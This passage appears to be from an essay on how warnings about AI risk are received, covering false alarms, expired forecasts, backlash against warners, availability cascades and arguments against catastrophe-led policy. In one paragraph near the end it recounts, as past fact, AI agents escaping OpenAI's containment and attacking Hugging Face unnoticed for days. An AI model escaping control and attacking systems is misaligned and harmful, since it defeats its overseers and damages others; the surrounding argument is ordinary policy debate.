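False alarms are also unavoidable for anyone who takes unlikely disasters seriously. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if a flood came. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. An official who evacuates each time the chance is just over 5% will be right to do so, but about 19 in 20 of those evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

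#### Predictions about AI that have expired

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Elon Musk's July 2020 prediction that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years was also too early.

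OpenAI raised a different kind of false alarm in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had already mocked the delay as a publicity stunt.

These cases don't show that AI is harmless, because a danger can be real even when forecasts get its date wrong. Still, it is reasonable to trust a forecaster's dates less after several misses. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If that doesn't happen, many people will remember the date but forget that Coxon only said it could happen.

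A correct probability estimate can also look wrong afterward. If Evan Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10% and correct, there would still be a 90% chance that everyone survived the decade and he looked like an alarmist. He would look just as wrong if governments prevented the disaster.

The best remedy is to state the probability anyway. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Advice that produced more false alarms lowered their trust, but giving the chance of freezing improved their trust and their decisions. People who warn about AI could also name milder events they expect sooner, so that others can check their record before the final date. Weather studies can't show how well this would work for warnings about extinction, though, because storms come back every year and people have seen what they do.

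### Hostility towards people who warn

The scientists who warned about ozone also faced backlash. After Sherwood Rowland linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, the head of a company that made aerosol valves complained to the chancellor of his university. A trade magazine speculated that Rowland was working for the KGB, and for years very few chemistry departments invited him to speak. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1995.

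Critics of people who warn about AI usually accuse them of having a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors. Others think talk of an all-powerful AI is good advertising for the companies that make AI.

AI companies that warn of the risk clearly have money at stake, and readers should discount their claims accordingly. But that doesn't make their claims false, and it can't explain warnings from people who have left the companies, such as Coxon and Hinton. The companies that dismiss the risk also have money at stake. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which is a related complaint.

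Opponents have also used money and the law. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, demanding private communications. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was behind them, but some of the groups had no connection to him and called the subpoenas intimidation. That November Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments from AI investors and executives, chose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York, as its first target.

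In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, according to *Wired*. The group said it was committed to non-violence. Threats like this are wrong and frightening, and they make it easier to portray peaceful critics as dangerous.

#### Partisan sorting

A warning can also become less convincing to one political party's supporters if the other party adopts it. In the late 1990s, nearly half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Scientists had gathered more evidence in the meantime, so that can't explain why Republicans became less convinced.

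AI hasn't divided Americans in this way so far. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took Coxon's warning seriously, and conservatives helped lead the protests against data centres. But agreement on climate change also seemed secure until party leaders took opposite sides on what to do about it. Campaigners who want to keep support from both parties have good reason not to attach AI safety to either party's wider programme.

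### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) makes the strongest argument against acting on public alarm. An availability cascade combines two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger believe in it because others seem to. In a reputational cascade, people with doubts keep quiet or go along to win approval.

Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the tap water is making children ill. The woman next door knows nothing about it, but believes him and repeats the story. A third neighbour hears it from both of them and counts this as two pieces of evidence, although there is only one. A fourth thinks the water is fine but says nothing for fear of seeming not to care about children, so the whole street appears to agree.

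Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They say these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but can also lead to wasteful or harmful laws. To reduce the harm, they propose peer review of government risk assessments, a public database of scientific information about risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands.

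Andreessen, who has invested heavily in AI, calls the theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in twenty years (Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*). But the theory applies to industry as well as to activists. Anyone who compares a Chinese model to Sputnik to win looser rules is also advancing an agenda by making one danger easier to recall. Cascades can also spread reassurance, as the students in the smoke-filled room showed.

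#### Who has the risk right?

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, concluded that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". This assumes that experts have good evidence and interpret it correctly. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, objected that arguments about risk are also arguments about values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis can hide those values. Two people may agree on how many deaths to expect from nuclear power and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to impose that risk on its neighbours.

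The objection is stronger still for AI. Sunstein's rule works well for tap water because scientists can test the water and count the people who fall ill. There are no such statistics for AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely. In the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups' final estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart. A government that promised to follow the experts would first have to choose which ones. Because experts have no agreed estimate, nobody can call public fear of AI irrational merely for differing from what some of them believe.

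The public may still be wrong, since most voters know less about AI than either group of forecasters did, and a cascade could mislead them in either direction. Governments therefore need to look at the reasons people give. When Hubinger and others at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, they had seen models that outsiders hadn't, so their agreement was stronger evidence than millions of reposts. But colleagues influence one another, so their views were not fully independent.

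### The case against policy led by catastrophe

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against building policy around catastrophe. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. That would leave time to find and correct problems. They also think ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access will do much to keep AI under control.

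Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can calculate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but neither method works for AI takeover. They worry most about what governments would do on the basis of such guesses. If governments let only a few licensed companies build powerful AI, those companies would gain enormous power, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening computer security and requiring companies to report incidents.

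Much of this is persuasive, especially the warning about concentrated power. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the more powerful of the two models, and the attack didn't require any hospital or bank to adopt AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which their programme would fix. But OpenAI had strong reasons to contain the agents and far more expertise than most companies, and it still took days to notice that they had escaped.

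The argument that nobody can reliably put a probability such as 10% on AI risk also applies to low estimates, so it doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore. Governments often have to prepare for dangers they can't put a number on. The negotiators in Montreal, for example, accepted real costs before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole.

Utilities and hospitals need years to replace insecure software, while the length of the tasks AI models can complete now doubles in less than four months. A temporary slowdown could give Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme time to work. To address their objection about power, a law could require the government to publish its evidence for any emergency order to stop a model, and make the order expire after a few months unless a court renewed it.
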